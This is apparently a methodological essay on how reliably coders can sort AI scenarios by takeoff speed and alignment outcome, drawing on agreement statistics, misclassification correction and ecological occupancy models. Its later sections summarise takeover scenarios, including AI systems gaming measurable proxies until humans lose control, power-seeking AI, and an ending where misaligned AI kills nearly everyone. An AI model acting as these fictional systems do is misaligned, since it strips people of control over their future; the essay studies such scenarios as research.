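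Hug reversed the outcome code for one country at a time and repeated the analysis. The conclusion changed when the country was Belgium, Ireland, Japan or New Zealand, the only four of the 16 whose combination of conditions no other country shares. When Hug reversed two codes at a time, the conclusion changed in more than 60 per cent of the runs. Error rates of this size are realistic, since Hug had estimated in earlier reanalyses of studies of civil war and protest that up to 20 per cent of yes-or-no outcomes were wrong.

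Miscoding a condition can do similar harm by moving a country to another combination. Belgium is the only country in the table with a strong left party, strong unions and corporatism but no social homogeneity. If a coder had judged Belgium homogeneous, it would have joined Austria and the Nordic countries, which meet all four conditions. Its own combination would then be empty, and the route through a strong left party would disappear from the results.

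Some QCA results also depend on assumptions about combinations with no cases (logical remainders). Cooper and Glaesser, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, discuss the standard procedure for such data, which produces a complex, an intermediate and a parsimonious solution. The complex solution assumes nothing about the empty combinations. The parsimonious solution uses whatever assumptions give the shortest answer, and the intermediate solution uses only those the analyst can defend with theory.

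Hug's main analysis leaves out the empty combinations. If they are included, the shortest answer for the 16 countries is that strong unions and corporatism are together enough for a strong welfare state. This answer relies on an assumption about one empty combination, that a country with both conditions but neither a strong left party nor a homogeneous population would have a strong welfare state. In the data, the Netherlands has corporatism but none of the other three conditions, and no strong welfare state. If a coder had underrated Dutch unions, the Netherlands would belong in the empty combination, and the shortest answer would be false.

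More cases would fill some of the gaps but also create more opportunities for error. *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* finds through computer simulations that the method often needs large data sets to recover even a simple causal model, while large data sets are harder to keep free of errors. A researcher who inferred from the blank for slow takeoff and failed alignment that slow takeoff protects against failure would face the same difficulty, as well as the problem that the cases are invented.

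Researchers can ask whether a lone counterexample is likely to be a coding error. Hug applies a test by the political scientists Braumoeller and Goertz to the hypothesis that a strong welfare state requires a strong left party. Of the ten countries without such a party, only Ireland has a strong welfare state. With only ten countries, the true rate of exceptions could plausibly be as low as 0.5 per cent. Hug had no measured error rate for the data, so he assumed that one country in 16, or about 6 per cent, was miscoded. Since 0.5 is below 6, miscoding could account for Ireland, and the test does not reject the hypothesis. But Hug calculates that the test would fail to reject a false hypothesis almost 60 per cent of the time here. A researcher could use the same reasoning to dismiss the only gradual failure in a collection of AI stories as a coding error, when rereading the story would be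 far more informative.

### Correcting the counts

The test would be more convincing with a measured error rate. One way to measure it is to compare coders' work with the codes experts assigned to the same texts. This produces a misclassification matrix, a table showing, for each true category, the probability that a coder chooses each available category. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, estimated such matrices by comparing test coders' choices with the "gold standard" codes of a long-running project on party manifestos.

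Once researchers have the matrix, they can work backwards from the observed shares to the true ones. Grimmer and colleagues give an example with two categories whose true shares are 70 and 30 per cent. A coder who is right 80 per cent of the time about both will put 62 per cent of texts in the larger category, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Reversing the calculation recovers the 70 per cent:

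(0.62 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70

A coder puts a text in the category with probability 0.80 when it belongs there (the hit rate) and 0.20 when it doesn't (the false-positive rate).

The corrected count for a nearly empty cell depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Suppose a coder puts 4 of 100 stories in a cell and has a hit rate of 80 per cent. The corrected count is 3.8 stories if the false-positive rate is 1 per cent, 1.3 if it is 3 per cent, and less than zero if it is 5 per cent. An expert who checked 100 stories that don't belong in the cell and found that the coder had put three of them there could conclude only that the false-positive rate was probably between about 0.6 and 8.5 per cent. With that range, the cell could hold several stories or none.

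The correction is even less useful for a cell that coders left blank. It treats the observed share as exactly what the error rates would produce on average, so it returns zero or a negative number. It can show that a cell only looks occupied, but it cannot recover a missing story or identify which of the four stories in the example are misplaced.

Takeoff speed has no expert master coding comparable to the one for manifestos. Even for manifestos, which political scientists have coded for decades, researchers dispute how large the errors are. McDonald and Budge argue in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)* that one of two earlier assessments greatly overstated the data's reliability and that the other understated it.

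Grimmer and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need expert codes. They assume that when two coders agree they are right, that when they disagree one of them is right, and that each coder is equally accurate in every category. They then search for all the misclassification matrices that fit the data and report the range of true shares these imply. In their two-category example, the true share of the larger category is 70 per cent, but a second coder puts it at 66 per cent and the two coders' figures average 64. Assuming only that each coder is right at least 65 per cent of the time gives a range of 45 to 98 per cent. Adding the other assumptions narrows it to about 70 to 76 per cent. This narrower range is only as credible as the assumptions, because most of its precision comes from them.

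Grimmer and colleagues applied the method to a study of how the American press covers income inequality, in which two coders classified 121 news stories and agreed on 88 per cent. Each coder put about 11 or 12 per cent of the stories in the category for inequality. If their figures were taken as exact, the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 12 per cent. Allowing for the small number of stories widened that range to between 0 and 19 per cent. These limits are deliberately cautious, since they are the extremes from 100 resamplings of the data. Even so, the lower limit was zero for a category that both coders had used more than a dozen times.

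The assumption of equal accuracy is weak for scenario grids, where rare categories may well be the hardest to recognise. In simulations that violated this assumption, the ranges contained the true shares only 65 per cent of the time. The assumption that one coder is always right may seem just as doubtful when a story has no single correct reading. But Grimmer and colleagues show that the range can also be read as the set of answers obtained by giving different weight to each coder's understanding of the categories, which is probably the better reading for takeoff speed.

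With more coders, researchers can estimate how often each one errs without knowing the true codes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for this, developed with patient records in mind. Researchers can start with a provisional category for each text, such as the majority's choice, and use these categories to estimate each coder's error rates. They then use those rates to calculate new probabilities for each text's true category, giving more weight to coders who seem more accurate. They repeat the two steps until the estimates barely change.

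This can overturn a majority. Suppose two coders call the takeoff in *Drift* moderate and a third calls it slow. The first two each get an estimated 88 per cent of moderate takeoffs right but mistake 40 per cent of slow ones for moderate. The third recognises an estimated 97 per cent of slow takeoffs and mistakes only 1.5 per cent of moderate ones for slow. If slow and moderate takeoffs are equally common, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the third coder is right.

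Two coders are too few for this. For a single yes-or-no category, their table gives three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: how common the category is, and two error rates for each coder. Three coders give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. The collection also needs enough slow takeoffs to estimate each coder's error rate on them. The standard version assumes that coders err independently within each true category, so if they all share a bias, their shared mistakes will count as correct.

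### Borrowing from ecology

Ecologists have a closer equivalent of the blank cell. A surveyor who visits a pond and hears no toads cannot tell whether the pond has none or the toads were quiet. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, solve this with repeated visits. If a species occupies a share ψ of sites and a visit to an occupied site detects it with probability p, the probability of hearing nothing on T visits is

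ψ(1 − p)ᵀ + (1 − ψ)

The first term covers occupied sites where every visit missed the species, and the second covers sites that are really empty. Sites with both detections and misses show how large p is, which makes it possible to estimate how many of the sites with no detections are occupied.

Volunteers in Maryland heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetlands, or 34 per cent. The model estimated that toads occupied 49 per cent of the wetlands. The estimate was rough, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, even though volunteers had visited each site nine times on average.

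The same formula applies to a scenario grid if cells are treated as sites and coders as visits. Dividing the first term by the whole sum gives the probability that a blank cell is really occupied. This example assumes that a quarter of the cells in a five-variable grid contain one story each, and it ignores stories that coders wrongly move into a cell. At a kappa of 0.80, a cell that one coder left blank has a 9 per cent chance of being occupied, and a cell that two coders left blank has a 3 per cent chance. At a kappa of 0.49, a cell that two coders left blank still has a 13 per cent chance.

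Those figures take ψ and p as known, but a real study would have to estimate them. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, the estimates were reasonable with five or more visits if each had at least a 30 per cent chance of detecting the species. With only two visits, equivalent to the two coders many projects have, that chance had to be at least 50 per cent, and the results were still imprecise.

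A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes there are no false detections. Coders make one whenever they put a story in the wrong cell, and ecologists have found that surveyors make them too. In *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011) tested the earlier model on an experiment in which observers listened to recorded frog calls, so the true status of each site was known. Because it ignored false detections, the model overestimated the share of occupied sites by nearly 80 per cent.

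Miller and colleagues' solution requires some detections that are certain to be correct. In a field study of three frog species, they treated a detection as uncertain if the calls were far enough apart for the listener to count individual frogs. Hearing overlapping calls or capturing a frog counted as certain. The estimated probability of a false detection on a single listening visit to an unoccupied site was 3 per cent or less for every species. Yet accounting for false detections cut the estimated share of sites with pickerel frogs by more than half. Small error rates add up over many visits, as they do over 20 stories in a neighbouring cell. At the 2.7 per cent estimated for pickerel frogs, 30 visits to a site without pickerel frogs would have a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one false record. The strength of the evidence for false detections varied by species, and the bullfrog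 data slightly favoured the model without them.

An AI story's placement would be most certain, like the identification of a frog in the hand, when it rests on explicit statements, such as a dated announcement of human-level AI and another of systems far beyond it. A placement that depends on inference would count as uncertain. Coders could record this difference, although a shared misreading of a statement that seems explicit would undermine the method. In Miller and colleagues' simulations, keeping uncertain detections and modelling their errors gave better estimates than discarding them. This is a reason to label ambiguous stories and keep them in the data, contrary to GAO's advice.

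## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The frog-call experiment exposed the flaw in the occupancy model because the experimenters knew which sites had frogs. Researchers can test agreement coefficients similarly by giving coders a task with known answers and checking whether the coefficients reflect the coders' accuracy. Such experiments are uncommon. Methodologists have mostly used algebra, invented examples and computer simulations to argue about kappa, alpha and other coefficients.

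### Judging the lengths of bars

In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked more than 300 people in 53 cities to judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The only real choice was between the two longest bars, which differed by one to eight pixels. Some tasks added two, four or six much shorter bars as extra categories, which received less than 3 per cent of all judgements.

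The experimenters matched the judgements into 9,950 pairs, each containing two people's answers to the same item. They drew on these pairs to build 384 sessions of 100 pairs, using each pair about four times on average. The sessions covered every combination of four numbers of categories, eight levels of difficulty and three degrees of skew. In the most skewed sessions, one of the two main answers was correct 99 times out of 100. Because each session mixed real judgements from different pairs of people, lasting differences between two individual coders, such as an optimist and a pessimist, had little chance to show up.

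Because Zhao and colleagues had set the lengths, they could count how often two people agreed on a wrong answer. People who guess between two bars are as likely to agree on the wrong one as on the right one, so the researchers took chance agreement to be twice the rate of agreement on wrong answers. They subtracted this from total agreement and called the result true reliability. On average, the raters agreed on 68.5 per cent of items and were both wrong on 6.5 per cent, so chance agreement was 13 per cent and true reliability was 0.555.

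True reliability is closely related to accuracy. If there are only two possible answers and raters are right with average probability a, true reliability equals 2a − 1. A value of 0.555 means that the raters were right about 78 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore tests how well each coefficient tracks accuracy.

| Coefficient | Squared correlation with true reliability | Average value (true figure 0.555) | Average size of error |
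|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| S | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Percent agreement, which textbooks warn against, predicted true reliability best. Kappa and alpha predicted it worst, underestimating it by about 31 points on average. S was nearly exact on average, but only because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Going from two categories to eight raised S from 0.40 to 0.64 and AC1 from 0.47 to 0.66, although coders almost never used the extra categories and true reliability hardly changed.

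Skew did the most damage to kappa and alpha:

| Split of correct answers | True reliability | Percent agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 75–25 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 99–1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The raters did equally well whatever the split, but kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Across all sessions, skew accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in kappa, almost as much as true reliability did. Mixing sessions with such different splits was bound to put kappa at a disadvantage in the comparison, but controlling for skew would raise its squared correlation with true reliability only to about 0.44.

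Part of the 31-point shortfall arises because kappa and true reliability are on different scales. When the correct answers split evenly and the raters err independently, kappa is the square of true reliability as Zhao and colleagues define it. Raters who are right 90 per cent of the time would have a true reliability of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.64, both correct. The difference in scale probably explains most of the 18-point gap in the 50–50 sessions, but it can't explain the 52-point gap at a 99–1 split, the one that matters for rare categories.

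Difficulty affected the raters far more than any other factor. When the bars differed by eight pixels, true reliability was 0.82 and chance agreement only 2 per cent. When they differed by one pixel, true reliability fell to 0.14 and chance agreement rose to 38 per cent, so nearly three quarters of all agreement occurred by chance. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement fell from 63 per cent on the easiest task to 51 per cent on the hardest, when it should have risen. Accurate raters reproduce any skew in the correct answers, which raises the estimate, while guessing spreads answers more evenly, which lowers it.

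Zhao and colleagues suggest subtracting about 15 points from percent agreement as a crude estimate of reliability. This works on average but badly at the extremes. On the hardest task, it would give 0.37 instead of 0.14. Coders often have to infer takeoff speed and alignment outcome, so these may well be among the harder variables to code, for which subtracting 15 points is much too little.

### The dispute over near-zero coefficients

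Alpha is still the standard choice in communication research, and kappa in most other fields. But *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes a growing number of critics since 2013. Krippendorff, Gwet, and Zhao, who presented an index in 2012, each have their own coefficient to defend.

Krippendorff's main defence is an example about a rare disease, which Gwet (2013) quotes at length and then attacks in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*. Two doctors give the same test to 1,000 people. Each finds one case, in a different person, so they agree on the other 998 people. Kappa is −0.001 and alpha is −0.0005, whereas AC1 would be 0.998. Krippendorff argues that the near-zero figures are right, because nobody should trust a doctor who treats patients based on a test that has produced no agreed diagnosis.

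Gwet replies that an agreement coefficient should be high when people agree, and that a test's ability to detect a rare disease is a separate matter that needs a different experiment. He also reverses the example. If 999 people in 1,000 had the disease and the doctors agreed on 998 of them, kappa and alpha would still be close to zero, which he takes as proof that the low values have little to do with the quality of the test. But a useless test that declared everyone ill would produce at least as much agreement. The doctors' results give no evidence that the test can identify a healthy person, so the reversed example fits Krippendorff's argument just as well.

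Krippendorff interprets an alpha of zero as a sign that coders either cannot distinguish the items or are assigning codes at random. If almost every item gets the same code, a sample contains very little evidence about whether coders can tell the categories apart, however often they agree. Krippendorff therefore proposed measuring, alongside alpha, how much information a reliability sample contains.

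Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, answer that high agreement and low alpha can occur together even in samples that pass Krippendorff's test of sufficient information. They attribute this to task difficulty instead. People guess more when a task is hard, so a sound estimate of chance agreement should rise with difficulty, but alpha's estimate falls. The bar experiment supports their claim about alpha but not their claim that AC1's estimate rises strongly with difficulty, since the squared correlation between the two was only 0.009. As one remedy, they propose item response theory, a family of models that can estimate each item's difficulty and each coder's ability.

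They also complain that alpha penalises large samples. Their reason is that alpha exceeds Scott's pi, an older coefficient with almost the same formula, by (1 − pi)/(2n) for n items, which shrinks as the sample grows. For the 40 takeoff scenarios discussed earlier, the difference is less than 0.006, too small to affect any decision about a scenario grid.

The 99–1 sessions are the most instructive part of the experiment for a nearly empty cell. Raters who are right 78 per cent of the time will misplace about 22 of the 99 common items and will probably recognise the one rare item. Each rater would therefore put roughly 23 items in a category that contains one, and 22 if it contained none, so no one could tell an occupied category from an empty one on that evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that the raters' eyesight was as good as in the other sessions, but the raters' lists of rare items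 were almost useless, and a kappa of 0.04 reflects that fairly well.

The two sides therefore give different advice about a scenario grid. Zhao and colleagues recommend interpreting kappa and alpha more cautiously and trusting percent agreement and AC1 more. On their view, a low kappa for the cell that combines slow takeoff with failed alignment is no reason to discard the coding of the whole collection, since the coders may still be placing most stories correctly. On Krippendorff's view, the low value means that the coders have not yet shown they can recognise a gradual failure. Krippendorff has the better argument here, because the claim that the cell is empty, or nearly so, depends on that ability.

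If both coders say that none of 100 stories belongs in a cell, percent agreement is 100 and AC1 is 1, but kappa and alpha are undefined because their formulas require dividing zero by zero. Two attentive coders would produce this result if the cell were really empty, but so would two coders who couldn't recognize a gradual failure. If one coder moves a single story into the cell, kappa and alpha become exactly zero, however many stories the collection has.

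The coders need to read some stories that belong in the gradual-failure cell, because more agreement about stories outside it would not help. Krippendorff asks that a reliability sample represent the full diversity of the material, but a random sample of AI stories could easily contain no gradual failures.

### Manifestos with a master coding

The manifesto experiment by Mikhaylov and colleagues is closer to classifying books than the experiment with bars is, because its coders had to interpret political prose. The Comparative Manifesto Project estimates parties' policy positions by assigning the contents of their manifestos to categories. A single coder handles nearly every manifesto, and only once, so most of the published data include no second reading to compare with the first.

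The experimenters recruited volunteers trained in the coding scheme and gave them online tests using the project's sample manifestos. They compared the volunteers' codes with one another to measure reliability, and with the project's "gold standard" codes, category by category, to measure accuracy. The second comparison produced the misclassification matrices discussed in the previous section.

Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification was a serious and systemic problem in the project's data. They showed how it affects the left–right scale, the project's most widely used measure, and proposed simplifying the coding scheme significantly.

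Simplifying a scenario grid can remove some doubtful blanks. In the grid of seven invented stories, merging slow and moderate takeoff would leave one empty cell instead of three. *Drift* would count as a failure without a fast takeoff whether a coder dated human-level AI to 2030 or to 2032. But the researcher could no longer ask whether anyone has written about a failure that takes more than five years rather than two. That loss may be acceptable if coders cannot make the distinction consistently.

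The manifesto project's answer key is also less certain than a bar's length in pixels. Experts produced it by interpreting the same texts, so when a volunteer disagreed with it, the experts may sometimes have been wrong. Benoit, one of the experimenters, notes in his lecture slides that researchers typically use such comparisons to train coders or automated systems. In training, the key only has to represent what the people who wrote the codebook want.

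All three experimenters later helped test an alternative to expert coding. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) distributed political texts among large numbers of non-experts and obtained results comparable to those from expert readers. Agreement between experts and non-experts doesn't establish accuracy, but it is harder to attribute to shared training than agreement among experts. Averaging many readings can also cancel out individual mistakes when estimating a party's position. An average is less useful for a scenario grid, because a story halfway between moderate and slow must still be assigned to one cell. However, a large group of readers could reveal a split, such as 60 per cent considering *Drift* moderate and 40 per cent slow, which is more informative than either label.

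### Stories without an answer key

The bar experiment provides good evidence about how the coefficients behave, and strong evidence that difficulty causes error. Its support for percent agreement is harder to apply to scenarios, because all the items in a session were equally difficult, whereas a collection of AI stories contains many that are easy to classify and a few that are hard. Percent agreement mostly reflects the easy stories, and the story that might fill a blank cell is likely to be one of the hard ones.

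The raters also did not know how often each answer would be correct. Zhao and colleagues note that people doing other tasks do have expectations about this, and they suggest a follow-up experiment to test the effect. Someone who has read a lot of AI fiction may expect takeoff to be fast and code doubtful cases as fast, which would leave fewer slow takeoffs in the grid.

A more basic difference is that anyone can check the bars with a ruler. A rater who picks the shorter one has made a mistake, but two coders can date human-level AI in *Drift* differently without either being wrong. With no wrong answers to count, nobody can calculate the true reliability of their codes.

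Researchers could still write an answer key for parts of the story. The key could record that AI matches human scientists "early in the 2030s", and a coder who wrote 2036 would be wrong. The codebook would need a rule for turning that phrase into a takeoff speed, such as always counting from the first year of a vague period. A coder who counted from 2032 would then have broken the rule without necessarily misreading the story.

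## Why readers disagree about takeoff speed and alignment in published scenarios

Coders of published scenarios may not agree on what they are classifying, because writers on AI use "takeoff speed" and "alignment" to mean several different things. Two coders who date human-level AI in *Drift* differently do not have this problem, since they agree on what they are timing. Reading a few well-known scenarios closely can show what coders disagree about and whether more careful reading would settle it, but not how often they disagree.

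### Rival definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by elapsed time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days), which leaves no category for a takeoff of three weeks.

Authors also measure takeoff from different starting points. Bostrom starts at human-level AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts when a model can automate machine-learning engineering, and assumes takeoff lasts 18 months if a company develops AI at full speed. Sarma and colleagues describe a more sceptical position, in which AI that fully automates research could arrive a decade or more before AI that is superhuman at almost everything.

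In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19 per cent a year, far beyond anything in modern history. The test measures how abruptly growth accelerates, not how long the change takes. AI Impacts looked for precedents and found that world output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. By the same logic, that thousand-year doubling counts as a fast takeoff.

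AI can also improve steadily and still produce a fast takeoff by this test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that AI may have little effect on total output until shortly before it transforms the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Output that starts at 100 reaches 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. It more than doubles in the fourth year. If the same growth rates applied earlier, it rose by only 79 per cent in the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed. Sarma and colleagues note that the economic and elapsed-time definitions can also give different results if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it.

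Other writers care mainly about continuity, meaning whether AI improves smoothly or in a sudden leap. Many of them call a smooth takeoff "slow". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that this is badly misleading because a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time. It blames the term for years of people arguing past each other and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses graphs to make a similar point. If AI improves gradually, it is more capable at every date than it would be in a world still waiting for a single key insight.

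Some definitions of takeoff speed depend on more than the AI. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a soft takeoff is slow enough for significant human intervention. Nine months might be enough time for a company's engineers to intervene but not for a legislature. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that fast-takeoff scenarios assume both a short timescale and a large benefit from extra intelligence. When the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that acts at random progresses quickly, and superintelligence makes the work only 1.8 times as fast. A coder who looked only at dates would miss whether rapid progress came from extra intelligence or from easy tasks.

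### Rival definitions of alignment

The AI systems in the first part of Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) are aligned under some definitions and misaligned under others. They gradually take over tasks such as law enforcement and running companies. Their developers train them to hit measurable targets, such as reducing reported crimes, when people want less actual crime. The systems pursue these targets faithfully, and people slowly lose control of their future, with no single moment when the loss becomes irreversible.

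Clarke and Martin (2021), who compared this story with six others about AI takeover, distinguish the objective used in training from the goal the system ends up with. Outer alignment is the extent to which the training objective rewards what people want. Inner alignment is the extent to which the system's goal matches that objective. Christiano's crime-reducing system fails on outer alignment because reported crime is the wrong target, but passes on inner alignment because it pursues the target it was given. Coders asked only whether the system is "aligned" could therefore defend either answer.

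*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) describes outer misalignment differently, as an AI system misinterpreting the human objective or pursuing it harmfully. If developers chose a good training objective and the system learned a distorted version of it, Clarke and Martin would call this an inner failure, but a coder following Kilian and colleagues' wording could call it an outer one.

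Alignment can also mean that AI systems share their developers' goals, whether or not those goals are good. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses this standard in planning its scenarios.

Under the broadest definition of alignment, a future is aligned if humanity does well. Kilian and colleagues describe a future in which alignment is "under control" but cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance increase. Coders who judge the AI's goals would call this future aligned, while coders who judge the outcome would not.

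### Seven takeovers and one misreading

Clarke and Martin sorted their seven scenarios by speed, the number of AI systems that take over, and the type of alignment failure. They defined speed by whether capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
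| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

The table classifies scenarios by speed, number of AI systems and type of alignment failure, with two options for each. The scenarios fill seven of the eight possible cells, and the empty one is a fast takeover by many systems with an inner alignment failure. In "Flash economy", several AI systems become superintelligent over several months, which Clarke and Martin classify as fast but which would be moderate under Bostrom's categories. If it were reclassified as moderate, a second cell would be empty and no scenario in the table would have a fast takeover by many systems.

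Clarke and Martin warned that they might have misinterpreted other people's scenarios, and they invited corrections. They later added that they had received none. But a discussion in the comments shows how a careful reader can misread an author's assumptions.

The disagreement was about Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Clarke and Martin had mentioned it only as an elaboration of part 2 of "What failure looks like". A commenter objected that Carlsmith's analysis applied to all the scenarios. The respondent agreed about most of them but made an exception for the brain in a box, a single system that rapidly becomes superintelligent, because Carlsmith seemed to assume that takeoff would not be extremely fast and people would have time to decide whether to deploy a dangerous system.

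This reading rested partly on a passage about conditions that some people think a catastrophe would require. Carlsmith wrote that serious risks could arise without these conditions and that he would not assume any of them. The commenter pointed out that not assuming something is different from assuming its opposite. Carlsmith then confirmed that he meant the analysis to cover fast and slow takeoff, one system or many, and inner and outer misalignment, provided that the AI systems seek power and this leads to catastrophe.

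An author who does not assume a fast takeoff has not ruled one out, so coding Carlsmith's report as "slow" would remove it from half the cells it was meant to cover. One of those is the empty cell in Clarke and Martin's table (fast takeoff, many systems and inner misalignment), a combination that Carlsmith's list includes. Whether the report fills that cell depends on what the researcher is looking for. Its analysis applies there, but a planner who wants to know how such a takeover might unfold would still need a story.

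Carlsmith explained that parts of the report were aimed at people who think humanity is safe unless a brain-in-a-box scenario occurs, so it pays particular attention to deployment decisions, warning signs and ways to correct mistakes. That emphasis is easy to mistake for an assumption, so the misreading was understandable. Carlsmith was available to say what he had meant, but coders can't count on that. Even when an author replies, researchers have to decide whether their codes describe the text or the author's intentions.

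### Categories that look alike

Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of possible developments in AI, including different takeoff speeds. Two working documents from the project, *Definitions for Conditions* and the worksheet *AI Alternative Futures*, define the speeds differently from the published paper.

| | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, published appendix | Decades or longer | Months or years, less than a decade; continuous | Minutes, hours or days |
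| *Definitions for Conditions* | Decades or longer | Many months to years, less than a decade; continuous | (no category) |
| *AI Alternative Futures* | Multiple decades or longer to reach high-level AI | Months to years; "semi-discontinuous" | Hours, days or months |

A takeoff that lasts three months is moderate in the published version but could be moderate or fast in the worksheet. The worksheet's slow category also seems to measure the time taken to reach high-level AI, not what happens afterwards. *Definitions for Conditions* has no fast category for takeoff, but mentions the standard "foom" scenario, an explosive takeoff, under its highest capability level.

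All three versions divide moderate takeoff into two categories, roughly according to whether change takes society by surprise or competitors pursue it deliberately. Two coders could agree that a takeoff lasted three years and still choose different categories if they disagreed about how well governments had prepared.

The project acknowledged these weaknesses. Its call for participants, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, describes the conditions as "relatively imprecise and difficult to measure", and Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" in a forum comment. A researcher who borrowed the categories for a scenario grid would inherit this ambiguity, which matters more when coders are determining which kinds of stories have been published than when experts are giving broad impressions of the future.

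The Centre for Future Generations used more exact definitions. One of its 25 yes-or-no parameters was "discontinuous take-off", which is a yes if a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. This is easier to apply than "moderate", at least if the story specifies how much research is automated, but it puts a six-week takeoff in the same category as a 60-year one.

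The Centre built its scenarios from nine core parameters. It left out discontinuous takeoff because it saw the main effect as a higher chance of misalignment. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) plot the finished scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is, and they acknowledge that neither axis is precisely defined. A reader could not tell from the chart how to code a scenario's takeoff.

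"Scalable alignment" was a core parameter. It is true if someone knows a method that robustly makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer give accurate feedback. The value depends on what people know, not on how the scenario ends. It is true if a company knew such a method but didn't use it and catastrophe followed, and false if nobody knew one but the AI turned out to be benevolent.

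The Centre also discarded scenarios in which scalable alignment was missing and AI had not greatly accelerated its own development, reasoning that misalignment would be less of a concern in those futures. This is a sensible way to keep the set manageable, but it removes many of the combinations closest to slow takeoff with failed alignment. A lack of such scenarios in the set would reflect the Centre's priorities rather than what others have written.

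Exact thresholds do not prevent mistakes either. The Centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year in its list of parameters, but describes the same parameter as a lead of at least one year when explaining which combinations it discarded. Coders working from different parts of the document would give opposite answers about the same story.

### Three stories under two codebooks

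*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario with two endings. By March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has AI that outperforms the best human programmers. That autumn, evidence emerges that its latest model is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the model, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, and AI systems later kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the model down and develops safer ones. Superintelligence arrives in spring 2028 and obeys a small committee of company leaders and government officials. Poverty recedes and many diseases become curable.

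Suppose two teams code both endings and part 1 of "What failure looks like". Each team has a reasonable codebook:

- Codebook A uses Bostrom's categories of elapsed time. Alignment succeeds if AI systems pursue the objectives their developers trained them to pursue.
- Codebook B uses Clarke and Martin's definition of speed, under which takeoff is fast if capabilities jump far ahead of the past trend and slow otherwise. Alignment succeeds if people in general keep control of their future.

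| Story | Codebook A | Codebook B |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Moderate, failed | Fast, failed |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Moderate, successful | Fast, failed |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Moderate, successful | Slow, failed |

Both endings of *AI 2027* take months or a little over a year to get from superhuman programming to superintelligence, so takeoff is coded as moderate under codebook A. Under codebook B it is coded as fast, in line with Clarke and Martin's treatment of "Flash economy". Takeoff in Christiano's story is coded as moderate under A, following *Definitions for Conditions*, which lists both parts of the essay that way. Alignment in Christiano's story is coded as a success under A because the systems pursue the targets they were given, however badly chosen, and as a failure under B because people lose control.

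Every story falls in a different cell under codebook A than under codebook B, and no cell is occupied under both. The cell for slow takeoff with failed alignment, for example, is empty under A but contains Christiano's story under B. Yet two coders on the same team could agree on every code and report a kappa of 1 for any variable whose codes vary across stories. Agreement within a team doesn't measure how much its classifications differ from the other team's.

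If team A adopted only team B's definition of alignment, it would classify all three stories as moderate takeoff with failed alignment. If it adopted only B's definition of takeoff, each story would fall into a different category, and Christiano's would count as slow takeoff with successful alignment. Team A would classify any of the stories as slow takeoff with failed alignment only if it adopted both definitions.

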